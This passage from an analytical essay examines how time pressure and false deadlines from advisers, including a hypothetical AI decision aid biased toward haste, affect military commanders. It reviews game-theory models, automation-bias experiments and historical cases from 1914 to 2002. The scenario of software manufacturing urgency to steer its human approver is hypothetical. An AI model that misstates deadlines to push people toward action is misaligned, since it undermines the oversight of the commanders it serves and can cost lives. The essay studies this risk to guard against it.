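So far the commander has not adjusted for any bias in the software. If she knew that it was biased towards haste, she could discount its claims, and economists have worked out how much information she could still get from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't and sends her a message about it. The two want somewhat different actions. Economists call this cheap talk because messages cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them.

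*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a common version with numbers. The fact, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker chooses an action *y* and loses (y − θ)², while the adviser loses (y − θ − b)². The adviser therefore always wants an action higher than the decision-maker's ideal by *b*, the bias. In the colonel's case, θ could be how urgent the threat really is and *y* how hastily she responds.

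If the commander believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would add *b* to each one. She would learn to subtract it, the adviser would add more, and the figures would lose their meaning. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the numerical version, the maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 there is only one, so the message carries no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

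With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line between the two ranges falls at 0.3. The commander responds at 0.15 if the adviser reports "not urgent" and at 0.65 if the adviser reports "urgent". An adviser who sees a true value of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the commander's two responses, so neither report is better for the adviser than the other. "Urgent" then covers 70% of all cases. The commander is right on average, but she can't distinguish a threat that is minutes away from one that is hours away.

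The theorem therefore describes a loss of detail rather than a successful deception, and it assumes that the commander knows the size of the bias. The colonel doesn't know whether her software has one. If it does and she takes its figures literally, the deadline she works to will be too early.

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, studied advice about when to act and found that how much an adviser can convey depends heavily on the direction of its bias. An adviser that prefers to wait can often convey everything it knows, because by the time it recommends acting, the decision-maker's own preferred moment has passed and she has no reason to wait longer. If the adviser prefers to act early, she has a reason to wait longer than it recommends, and only part of its information gets through. Their model also implies that she can do better by handing the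 decision to an adviser that favours haste, because the decision then uses information she would otherwise lose. That result is a poor guide for the colonel, who doesn't know what the software is pursuing.

A learning algorithm may not settle into any of these equilibria. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the adviser with a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. When the algorithm was biased, it never settled on a fixed set of messages. Over part of the range, it kept adopting messages that had stood for higher values, and the meaning of each message kept shifting. Yet in their simulations both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the 1982 model.

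That encouraging result depends on the decision-maker always knowing how the algorithm currently behaves. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if she adapted more slowly than the algorithm, its messages might become more and more extreme and could eventually carry no information. The colonel would be closer to this position if developers had recently updated her software and she still interpreted its deadlines as if they came from the old version.

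### Offers that expire

A deadline can also change a decision without any message about the merits of the choice. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) studies sellers who discourage customers from looking elsewhere. A buyer learns what a product is worth to her and can then leave, at some cost, to find out what a rival offers. Normally she can come back and buy if the rival is disappointing, but a seller who makes an "exploding offer" will not serve her later. Similarly, a commander who takes time to check can no longer strike once the window has expired.

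In one example, the product and the alternative each have a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and looking at the alternative costs 1/18. A buyer who can return buys without looking only if the product's value to her exceeds its price by at least 2/3. With an exploding offer, a difference of 4/9 is enough. The seller charges the same price and makes the same profit either way, but the share of purchases made without looking rises from 20% to 100%, and buyers as a group are about 6% worse off. Buyers accept the same product more readily because looking elsewhere now means giving it up.

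Armstrong and Zhou find that whether exploding offers are more profitable than letting customers return depends on the shape of demand. For a discount for buying immediately to be more profitable than letting customers return on the same terms requires a weaker condition, and in the example the discount raises profit by about 13%. They also show that if returning costs the buyer anything and the seller can't commit to a later price, the result is the same as an exploding offer, because buyers expect the seller to raise the price if they come back and so don't return.

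Their theorems concern rational buyers and deadlines that sellers enforce. They discuss false deadlines only in a footnote, where they say that a seller who falsely claims "now or never" will often profit if some buyers are gullible enough to believe it. This remark is the closest they come to manufactured urgency, and it extends their argument but is not a separate theorem.

The military case also differs in who controls the deadline. A seller can make an offer expire by refusing to sell tomorrow, but a decision aid can only report when the enemy will attack. If its claim is false, the commander had time to check before striking. However, a customer can doubt a seller's deadline because a seller who wants her money today will probably want it tomorrow too. The commander can't doubt the aid's deadline on those grounds, because an enemy brigade has no interest in giving her a second chance.

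## What time pressure does to the person who approves

The decision-window calculation was based on the assumption that a commander weighs her losses correctly however little time she has. Real people may look for less information or trust the software more when they are short of time. A false deadline would then do more damage than calculated, because it would also weaken the checks the commander still has time to make. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for decades, but few of the people they tested were soldiers.

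### Soldiers and civilians offered wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, followed advice on a simple military task. Each person decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly chose whether the advice was right.

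People changed their answers 23% of the time. A well-tested human analyst influenced them most, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI. The AI swayed people who knew a little about AI most easily. The estimated chance of a change was 25% for people in the middle of the range of AI background, compared with 20% for those at the bottom and 16% for those at the top.

These figures include changes towards good advice, so they measure influence rather than error. They are also weak evidence about the effect of time, because the 7-second rounds used pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so someone who changed an answer may have lacked time or evidence. Horowitz and Kahn did not try to separate the two because they thought earlier research had firmly established the effect of time limits. Later experiments suggest that this effect is less certain.

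Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked at cases in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, in which an AI contradicted someone's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and civilians in 9%. But the advice was often right, so a better measure is how often people followed it when it was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, the researchers estimated this at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

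The gap is encouraging, but it has several possible causes. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decisions in war, and the researchers suspect that this helped, though they did not test it. The cadets also got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also students rather than officers with years of service.

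The cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of cases, almost the same share as the civilians. Whatever protected them from bad advice did not help them accept good advice, and a commander with the same habits might dismiss a real warning. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but software with a good reputation would also have more influence when it was wrong.

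People deferred to a machine much more often in simulated decisions to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, and a robot then commented on their answers. The robot disagreed at random, so its opinion contained no information, yet participants reversed their identifications and decisions to kill in most cases where it disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike design raised trust only modestly.

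The results may differ from those of the aircraft test because people in that test's easier rounds could compare the picture with a guide, whereas the people advised by the robot had little evidence to check its opinion against. The colonel has just as little to check the eleven-minute figure against.

### Adding a clock

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers have to vary the time limit and keep everything else the same. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues did this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which paid online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer first. Under time pressure, participants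 saw one timer for the whole session and another that gave them 60 seconds for each puzzle.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the recommendation at the start followed 51% of the flawed recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in a second experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or with none.

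| Second experiment | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed advice followed, when advice came first | 41% | 59% |
| Flawed advice followed, when people answered first | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, when advice came first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, when people answered first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy score, when advice came first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy score with no AI | 66% | 51% |

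The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically solid. The researchers call the smaller rise, among people who answered first, marginal.

The 60-second timer was not enforced. When it reached zero, it turned red and ran into negative numbers, but people could carry on with the puzzle. Both groups also had the same 20 minutes in total. The timer therefore took no time away from anyone, yet it made people work almost twice as fast and accept more bad advice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to manufactured urgency, but the timer openly showed a recommended time, and it was set by the experimenters, not the AI that gave the advice.

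Judging by the accuracy scores, relying on the AI was often reasonable. People who saw its advice first lost only three points under pressure, while those without an AI lost fifteen. Kahn (2025) gives a stronger example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they can. Deferring to software is dangerous when it has given a false reason to hurry, because the person then relies more on the source of the error.

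The averages also hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behavior in the first half of the session to predict who would rely too much on the AI in the second half, but personality questionnaires were of little use. If officers vary as much, the average resistance of a headquarters matters less than the resistance of the officer on duty.

### Experts and a ten-second countdown

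Trained experts might resist better than people solving puzzles online. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

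The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right without advice moved to the wrong side after seeing faulty advice. Of these errors, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it.

The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Their mistakes may also have been larger. When they followed faulty advice across the 25% line, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though 38 cases are too few to be sure.

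Experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI, as did those who were confident in their unaided estimates. But when experts felt confident about an answer they had given with the AI's help, they had usually relied on the AI more. An officer could therefore feel sure about an urgent recommendation without having checked it well.

The sample is small, and a countdown is an odd way to put pressure on a pathologist. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) noted in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, where they first reported the experiment, that the pressure in hospitals comes from the number of specimens waiting. The countdown makes the test less realistic for a hospital but more relevant to the colonel, who does face one.

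*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes a similar pattern. People followed a face-recognition system more when they had the least time, which was also when it helped them most. They did not accept its mistakes significantly more often under this pressure, but the simulated system made few mistakes, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

### When pressure does not increase reliance

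In some experiments, time pressure has instead made people rely less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, and cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

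Time pressure may therefore favour whichever answer a person considers first. The colonel has no estimate of her own when the alert arrives, so the first answer she considers is the software's.

*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure raises reliance "robust", but "mixed" seems fairer, because the studies it cites include work by Rosbach and the alien puzzles, where one of the two experiments found no clear effect. The paper then assumes this effect to validate a new measure of reliance, in a study that gave 20 people one hour to build web applications and another 20 people four hours.

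Evidence from soldiers outside the laboratory is thinner and partly disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on each target were probably wrong. In their view, the use of the software reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the 20-second reviews that some Israeli sources described are weak evidence about time pressure.

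*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found a good deal of distrust among participants, who doubted that a program could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but such self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people do not always know what influenced them. One participant called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice." A false deadline would reach the colonel as intelligence, which this participant was willing to use.

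### Deadlines that fraudsters invent

Criminals invent deadlines in phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In *Why Do People Get Phished?*, Vishwanath, Herath and colleagues (2011) surveyed the intended victims of a real attack and found that urgency cues drew people's attention away from other signs of deception. The survey relied on people's memory of the email, so it cannot prove that urgency caused anyone to respond.

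*Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of persuasion: authority, scarcity (such as an offer about to end) and the claim that other people had already agreed. Authority was the most effective at convincing people that a link was safe. People who made decisions less impulsively were less likely to trust a fraudulent email.

How people respond to a stranger's invented deadline is a limited guide to how they would respond to one from an official system. Someone who gets an email can usually delete it and has good reason to doubt the sender. The colonel's superiors gave her the software and expect her to use it, so its deadline carries the authority that worked best in the email experiment. She also knows that some military deadlines are real and that ignoring one could cost lives.

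### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* fired about seven minutes later. According to the official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned that the aircraft might be a threat.

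The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. Data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Someone in the control room warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. But he was also directing the fight with the gunboats and had little time to check what his crew told him.

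The crew had some reasons for their belief. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and an operator had briefly picked up a military code, which investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that after this report some of the crew unconsciously distorted later information to fit the attack they expected. The displays added to the problem because the large screens did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small console and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

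Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. This goes further than the investigation, which found that Aegis measured the altitude and the code correctly but that people decided what kind of aircraft it was. The case is still a useful warning against treating deference as the only danger, because the crew might have held their fire if they had relied more on the machine's altitude readings.

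The captain thought he had very little time because the crew had mistaken an airliner for an attacking fighter. If they had identified it correctly, he would not have had to decide whether to shoot. The reports of a descending fighter arguably amount to manufactured urgency, but they came from people under stress, and the correct data were available on the same ship.

The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that people are especially likely to rely too much on software when its output fits their expectations. The *Vincennes* crew held to their expectation of an attack although the recorded data contradicted it. If the software had also reported an attack, they would have had even less reason to look again.

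### Searching, deferring and comparing

Time pressure could make a false deadline more effective by leading people to search less, defer more to the software, or consider fewer alternatives. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people gave correct answers 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the loss seemed to come from missed targets rather than false alarms. This suggests that people stopped looking too soon, although they may also have looked at some targets without recognising them. An automated aid did not make up for the loss, and accuracy was slightly lower with it than without it.

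The evidence that time pressure narrows the range of alternatives people consider is older and less direct. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, the plan for a medical experiment, summarises psychological research in which people under pressure used fewer facts, gave more weight to possible bad consequences and searched less widely across their options. None of that research concerned advice from AI. Giving more weight to bad consequences could make the colonel either more or less likely to approve the strike, since losing an air base and bombing a force that was not about to attack are both bad. If her screen shows only the threat to the base, she will probably give more weight to losing it.

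Of the effects of time pressure, increased deference has the best direct evidence. Several experiments varied how much time people had and measured how closely they followed an automated adviser. Most found that people followed it at least somewhat more closely when they had less time. There is less evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of the adviser's mistakes. The second alien experiment found the clearest increase, but neither the pathologists nor the people matching faces clearly accepted more mistakes.

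Deference is also hard to separate from reduced searching. In the second alien experiment, people under time pressure spent much less time on each puzzle. Someone who has not worked through a problem has few grounds for disagreeing with the answer on the screen, even if they trust the software no more than before. The remedies would differ, since a warning about the software's faults might reduce misplaced trust but would not give the colonel time to look at the image.

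No published experiment appears to have tested how officers respond when an aid they normally trust gives them a false deadline. Researchers could have staff officers work for several weeks with software whose deadlines proved accurate, then overstate the urgency of a few deadlines and count how often the officers asked for another source before approving. A comparison group would receive the same recommendations with accurate deadlines.

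Existing results do not settle what would happen. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. By that evidence, several weeks of accurate advice would make the officers easier to mislead. The cadets' low error rate is a reason to expect more resistance, but the cadets had a picture to check the advice against, and nobody had misled them about the time.

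## Advisers who told leaders there was no time

Officers in that experiment would hear a false deadline from an adviser they had good reason to trust. Presidents, prime ministers and monarchs have been in a similar position with their generals and intelligence chiefs. In five well-known cases between 1914 and 2002, historians and official inquiries have since been able to compare what advisers said about how much time was left with what they knew. The deadline was not false in every case, and there is still disagreement about whether the advisers lied, made a mistake or believed what they said.

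### Mobilising for war, 1914

In late July 1914 Austria-Hungary was about to attack Serbia, which Russia wanted to protect. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, proposed calling up troops only in the four military districts that would face Austria, to avoid alarming Austria's ally Germany. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff for less than five months, at first agreed. His more experienced subordinates, above all Yuri Danilov, then told him that the staff had no proper plan for a partial mobilisation, and that a partial mobilisation would tie up trains and reservists needed for the full plan. If Germany joined the war halfway through, they warned, Russia might be unable to mobilise properly against either enemy.

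The generals also said that war with Germany was coming anyway, and that every day of delay was dangerous because Germany could mobilise much faster than Russia. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from his cousin, the German Kaiser, and allowed only partial mobilisation. The next day Yanushkevich and the war minister tried again by telephone, but the Tsar refused to discuss it. Sazonov, who now agreed with the generals, went to see him that afternoon and persuaded him in about an hour. Yanushkevich had promised Sazonov that once he received the order he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could reach him to reverse it. Germany declared war on 1 August.

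The Tsar could not check the railway argument himself, because only the general staff understood the timetables. Most historians think that argument was sound, but the claim that he could not wait is more doubtful. The historian L. C. F. Turner argued in 1968 that Russia would have gained from waiting, since more of the Austrian army would have become tied down in Serbia. Another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, thinks the Tsar and Sazonov ordered general mobilisation understanding that it would lead to war with Germany, because they had concluded that war was unavoidable. He rejects the idea that the generals rushed the Tsar into it. The generals probably believed both claims, but the strong evidence about the trains made the weaker claim about time easier to accept.

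On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered German mobilisation when his ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France out of the war. The German plan was to attack France first, but the Kaiser now wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told him this was impossible. In an account he wrote that November, Moltke recalled saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the attempt would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France, would have given him a different answer.

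Hermann von Staab, a general who had specialised in military railways, took Moltke's claim as an insult to the railway staff. In a 1925 book, he used timetables to argue that the railways could have taken four of the seven western armies to the east by the middle of August. Staab had years to work out what Moltke had to judge in one afternoon, and carrying soldiers to a front is easier than supplying them there. But Moltke's claim was too strong even by his own account, in which he and the Kaiser went on to agree that the army would deploy in the west as planned and could then send large forces east.

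If the change really was impossible that afternoon, Moltke was partly responsible. His staff had kept a plan for an eastern deployment up to date until he dropped it in 1913. Like the nuclear planners General Butler described, he had helped leave his ruler with only one usable option.

Moltke also had a motive to exaggerate. He had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that if war was unavoidable, it should come "the sooner the better", and the historian Annika Mombauer has shown how often he pressed for war. But he seems to have been in real distress that evening, which suggests he believed what he said. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding. Late that night the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked, and the invasion in the west went ahead, so nobody learned whether the army could have turned round.

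### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

President John F. Kennedy inherited a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. In March 1961, less than two months after he took office, CIA director Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, told him the landing could not wait much longer. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later summed up their argument as "now or never". The exiles were trained and restless, and Guatemala, where they had their camps, wanted them gone. The rainy season was close. Soviet fighter aircraft were on their way to Castro, and the Cuban pilots training to fly them would soon be home.

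Most of this was accurate. On 10 March the CIA's own forecasters, led by Sherman Kent, wrote a paper called *Is Time on Our Side in Cuba?* and concluded that Castro would probably grow stronger. The forecasters had no stake in the invasion, because Dulles and Bissell had not asked them to assess it. The Soviet fighters did arrive within months.

Even a real deadline can distract leaders from the question of whether the plan will work. Kennedy rejected the first landing site on 11 March because it was too conspicuous, and the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs four days later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that the original plan had a "fair" chance of success. The general who led their review later said this meant about 30%, but the paper did not give the number. Dulles added to the pressure of the deadline by warning Kennedy about what he called a disposal problem. If the operation did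 not go ahead, more than a thousand angry men would be free to tell everyone what they had been training for.

Kennedy had five weeks between the March meeting and the landing, plenty of time to ask Kent's staff whether Cubans were likely to rise against Castro, but he did not ask them. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. More than a hundred exiles died and nearly 1,200 were captured. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, concluded that autumn that the agency had failed to judge its chances realistically, and Bissell's staff wrote a long rebuttal.

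Dulles and Bissell seem to have believed their deadline. More importantly, they may have let Kennedy approve a small operation without making clear that they expected him to rescue it with a larger one. In 1984 the historian Lucien Vandenbroucke published an analysis of notes in which Dulles wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the president, if the landing ran into trouble, to authorise whatever it needed rather than let it fail. Bissell disputed Vandenbroucke's reading.

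### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. It was still morning in Washington, and President Lyndon Johnson decided that day to bomb North Vietnamese bases in reply.

| Washington time, 4 August | What happened |
|---|---|
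| Late morning | The destroyers report that they are under attack |
| 1:27 p.m. | Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, reports that many of the contacts look doubtful and suggests a complete evaluation before any further action |
| 4:08 p.m. | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discusses the doubts by telephone with Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific |
| 4:49 p.m. | The Pentagon sends the order to strike |
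| 5:23 p.m. | Sharp reports that he is satisfied the attack took place |
| 10:43 p.m. | The first aircraft take off |
| 11:36 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

In the four o'clock call, Sharp recommended holding the order until they had a definite indication that the attack had happened. McNamara agreed that they needed to be sure. But the launch was due at seven, so he kept the preparations going and gave Sharp until six to find out.

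Nothing the enemy was doing required a decision by six. The strike was punishment for an attack that was already over, if it had happened at all. The deadline came from the hours of daylight in the Gulf, a belief that a reprisal should be prompt, and Johnson's wish to announce it before Americans went to bed. The launch slipped by almost four hours without spoiling the plan. More than nine hours passed between Herrick's message and the first take-off. Officials spent some of that time gathering evidence that the attack was real, but nobody completed the evaluation Herrick had asked for.

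Sharp and McNamara were convinced mainly by intercepted North Vietnamese messages. The National Security Agency had supplied them, and one of its historians, Robert Hanyok, re-examined them in a study that stayed classified until 2005. He concluded that there had been no second attack and that analysts had mistranslated some messages, connected others to the wrong events and left out most of those that did not fit. Hanyok thought the analysts were covering up their own mistakes and found no sign that politicians had told them to. Edwin Moïse, who wrote a book on the incident, also concludes that there was no attack, but that Johnson and McNamara sincerely believed there had been one when they gave the order. Daniel Ellsberg, who started work at the Pentagon that same day, later accused them of lying to the public about how certain the evidence was.

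On 7 August Congress gave Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two votes against. In this case the adviser with the most direct knowledge of the facts had asked for more time, and his superiors had imposed a deadline on themselves.

### Israel's warnings to Washington, May 1967

Less than three years later Johnson faced another claim that there was no time, and he responded differently. In mid-May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt sent troops into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's border. He was responding in part to a false report from Soviet officials, who told Egypt on 11 May that Israel had gathered 13 brigades to attack Syria. The historian Michael Oren writes in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?* that Nasser's own commanders told him there was no such danger, and that he used the report as a pretext. On 22 May Nasser announced that he was closing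 the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port.

Two Israeli claims reached Washington on 25 May, one about time and the other about military strength. Foreign Minister Abba Eban arrived in the United States to find urgent telegrams in which his government warned that Egypt would launch a surprise attack in two days. He was to ask the United States to declare publicly that it would treat an attack on Israel as an attack on itself. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent an estimate that Soviet-backed Arab forces badly outgunned the Israeli military.

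The CIA's forecasters, still under Sherman Kent, appraised the Mossad estimate in five hours. According to *Getting it Right*, an account by the CIA's chief historian (Robarge, 2005), they did not think it was a serious estimate of the kind Israeli officials would give their own leaders. They thought it was "probably a gambit" to win military supplies, public commitments, approval for Israeli military initiatives and more pressure on Nasser.

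The forecasters could work so fast because others had already done much of the work. A CIA task force on the Arab-Israeli dispute had existed since early that year, and analysts had kept a running log of both sides' strength for months. The forecasters' question was also easier than the colonel's. Robarge notes that they could rely on military statistics and good information about weapons. Predicting whether Egypt would attack on Saturday would have required knowing what Nasser and his generals intended.

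American analysts also tried to answer that question. The historian William Quandt, quoted in History News Network's *Face It*, writes that they spent the night going through each item the Israelis had offered and concluded by morning that no attack was pending. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reported the result in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* (1967): "Our intelligence does not confirm this Israeli estimate." He added that Eban would not press the claim and had said the telegram would not have been written that way if he had been at home.

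Kent's staff judged the same day that it was "highly unlikely" that Nasser wanted a military showdown, according to the text in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Six-Day War* (1967). The CIA also estimated what would happen if that judgment was wrong. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Israel would gain control of the air over Sinai in 24 hours if it struck first, but if Egypt did, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. The harm from an unanswered attack, *M* in the earlier calculation, looked bearable from Washington, but in Tel Aviv it looked like the possible end of the country. Even if both governments had agreed on the chance of an attack, they could reasonably have disagreed about whether to wait.

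Johnson met Eban on 26 May. Johnson later recalled telling him that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them." He refused to airlift special military supplies and asked Israel not to strike first. Eban had said that his cabinet would decide on Sunday, but in Oren's account Johnson would not risk a confrontation with the Soviet Union because of an Israeli deadline. Quandt writes that the president disliked ultimatums and suspected the Israelis of pressing him into commitments, and that they lost credibility with him when he most needed to trust them.

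Johnson might have resisted the false deadline even without the CIA's quick, independent check. Mainprize (2023), in *A seat at the president's table?*, notes that several of his advisers already thought Israel would win, and that Eban himself told Pentagon officials that Israel expected to. Johnson also feared a clash with the Soviet Union and had little support in Congress for another war while he was fighting in Vietnam. Mainprize thinks he probably asked the CIA for its view in order to support a policy he had already chosen. Leaders can easily accept a check that agrees with what they already want, and nobody knows whether Johnson would have listened if the CIA had told him that Egypt was about to attack.

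#### Whether the Israelis believed it

The American ambassador in Tel Aviv, Walworth Barbour, thought they did. On 27 May he met Israeli officials who expected an air attack at any moment and said that intercepted Egyptian messages confirmed it. In his report, *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (Office of the Historian, 1967), he called their account emotional and "evidently sincere". When he told them that American analysts disagreed, they replied that his information was out of date, because the essential intelligence had arrived in the last few hours. He could not check this on the spot, and a claim based on new secret information is hard for an outsider to refute. Barbour also saw that the Israeli military was pressing Prime Minister Levi Eshkol very hard for permission to attack first.

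Israeli records suggest that on 25 May Eshkol believed the country was in immediate danger. But Yigal Allon, a minister and former general, had suggested that Israel attack and falsely tell the major powers it had just learned of an imminent Egyptian strike. Some Israelis may therefore have believed the warning, while others mainly found it useful. According to New Politics, a left-wing journal, Mossad head Meir Amit had told McNamara by 1 June that Israel and the United States did not differ on the military intelligence. The journal also quotes a 1982 speech by Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the war. Begin said that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and "We decided to attack him."

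Oren, by contrast, writes that leaders in Cairo had authorised an attack on southern Israel for 27 May, as the telegrams to Eban said. Johnson passed Eban's warning to the Kremlin. The Soviet ambassador visited Nasser at three in the morning to object, and Nasser cancelled the operation. Even Quandt, who otherwise presents the American analysts as correct, says in a footnote that Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, had ordered air strikes for that morning and that the Israelis "must have gotten wind of this".

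Historians disagree about whether Nasser ever approved the plan or whether it was Amer's own. Oren notes that the Arab archives remain closed, so the disagreement may not be settled soon. The distinction would have mattered little to Israel if the aircraft had taken off. By Oren's account, the Americans spent a night checking a true warning and judged it false. Kent's staff may have understood Nasser correctly and still missed what his army chief was doing. The warning about time could therefore have been accurate even though the estimate of the military balance that arrived the same day was a gambit. An adviser can exaggerate one claim and be right about another, but both claims hurt Israel's credibility.

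Johnson refused to give Israel the guarantee it wanted by its deadline, but he passed on the warning. Passing it on made sense whichever view was correct, since it required almost nothing of him. If Oren is right, it also prevented an attack that Johnson's analysts did not think was coming.

Israel's cabinet decided on 28 May to wait. On 2 June the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent Johnson a memorandum about his talks with Amit. The memorandum, CIA (1967), was declassified only in March 2026. Amit expected a decision within days and thought that Israel had already lost the "moment of surprise" by failing to strike the week before. Helms later recalled, in *Draft Briefing by Director of Central Intelligence Helms*, that on 3 June the CIA reported a rapidly growing belief in Israel that "time is running out". On 5 June Israel attacked, took the Egyptian air force by surprise and won the war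 in six days, rather than the three to four weeks Amit had predicted. Israel had not lost the element of surprise by waiting, although the previous week's diplomacy may have helped by making an attack look less likely.

### The "45 minutes" claim, 2002

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In the foreword Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that some of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction could be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them". The figure appeared in three other places in the text.

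It came from a single report that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had circulated about a month earlier. An established source had passed on something he had heard from a senior Iraqi officer. The report was vague, but intelligence staff thought it probably referred to the time needed to move chemical or biological shells from forward stores to units on a battlefield. Such shells could threaten an invading army but not reach Britain.

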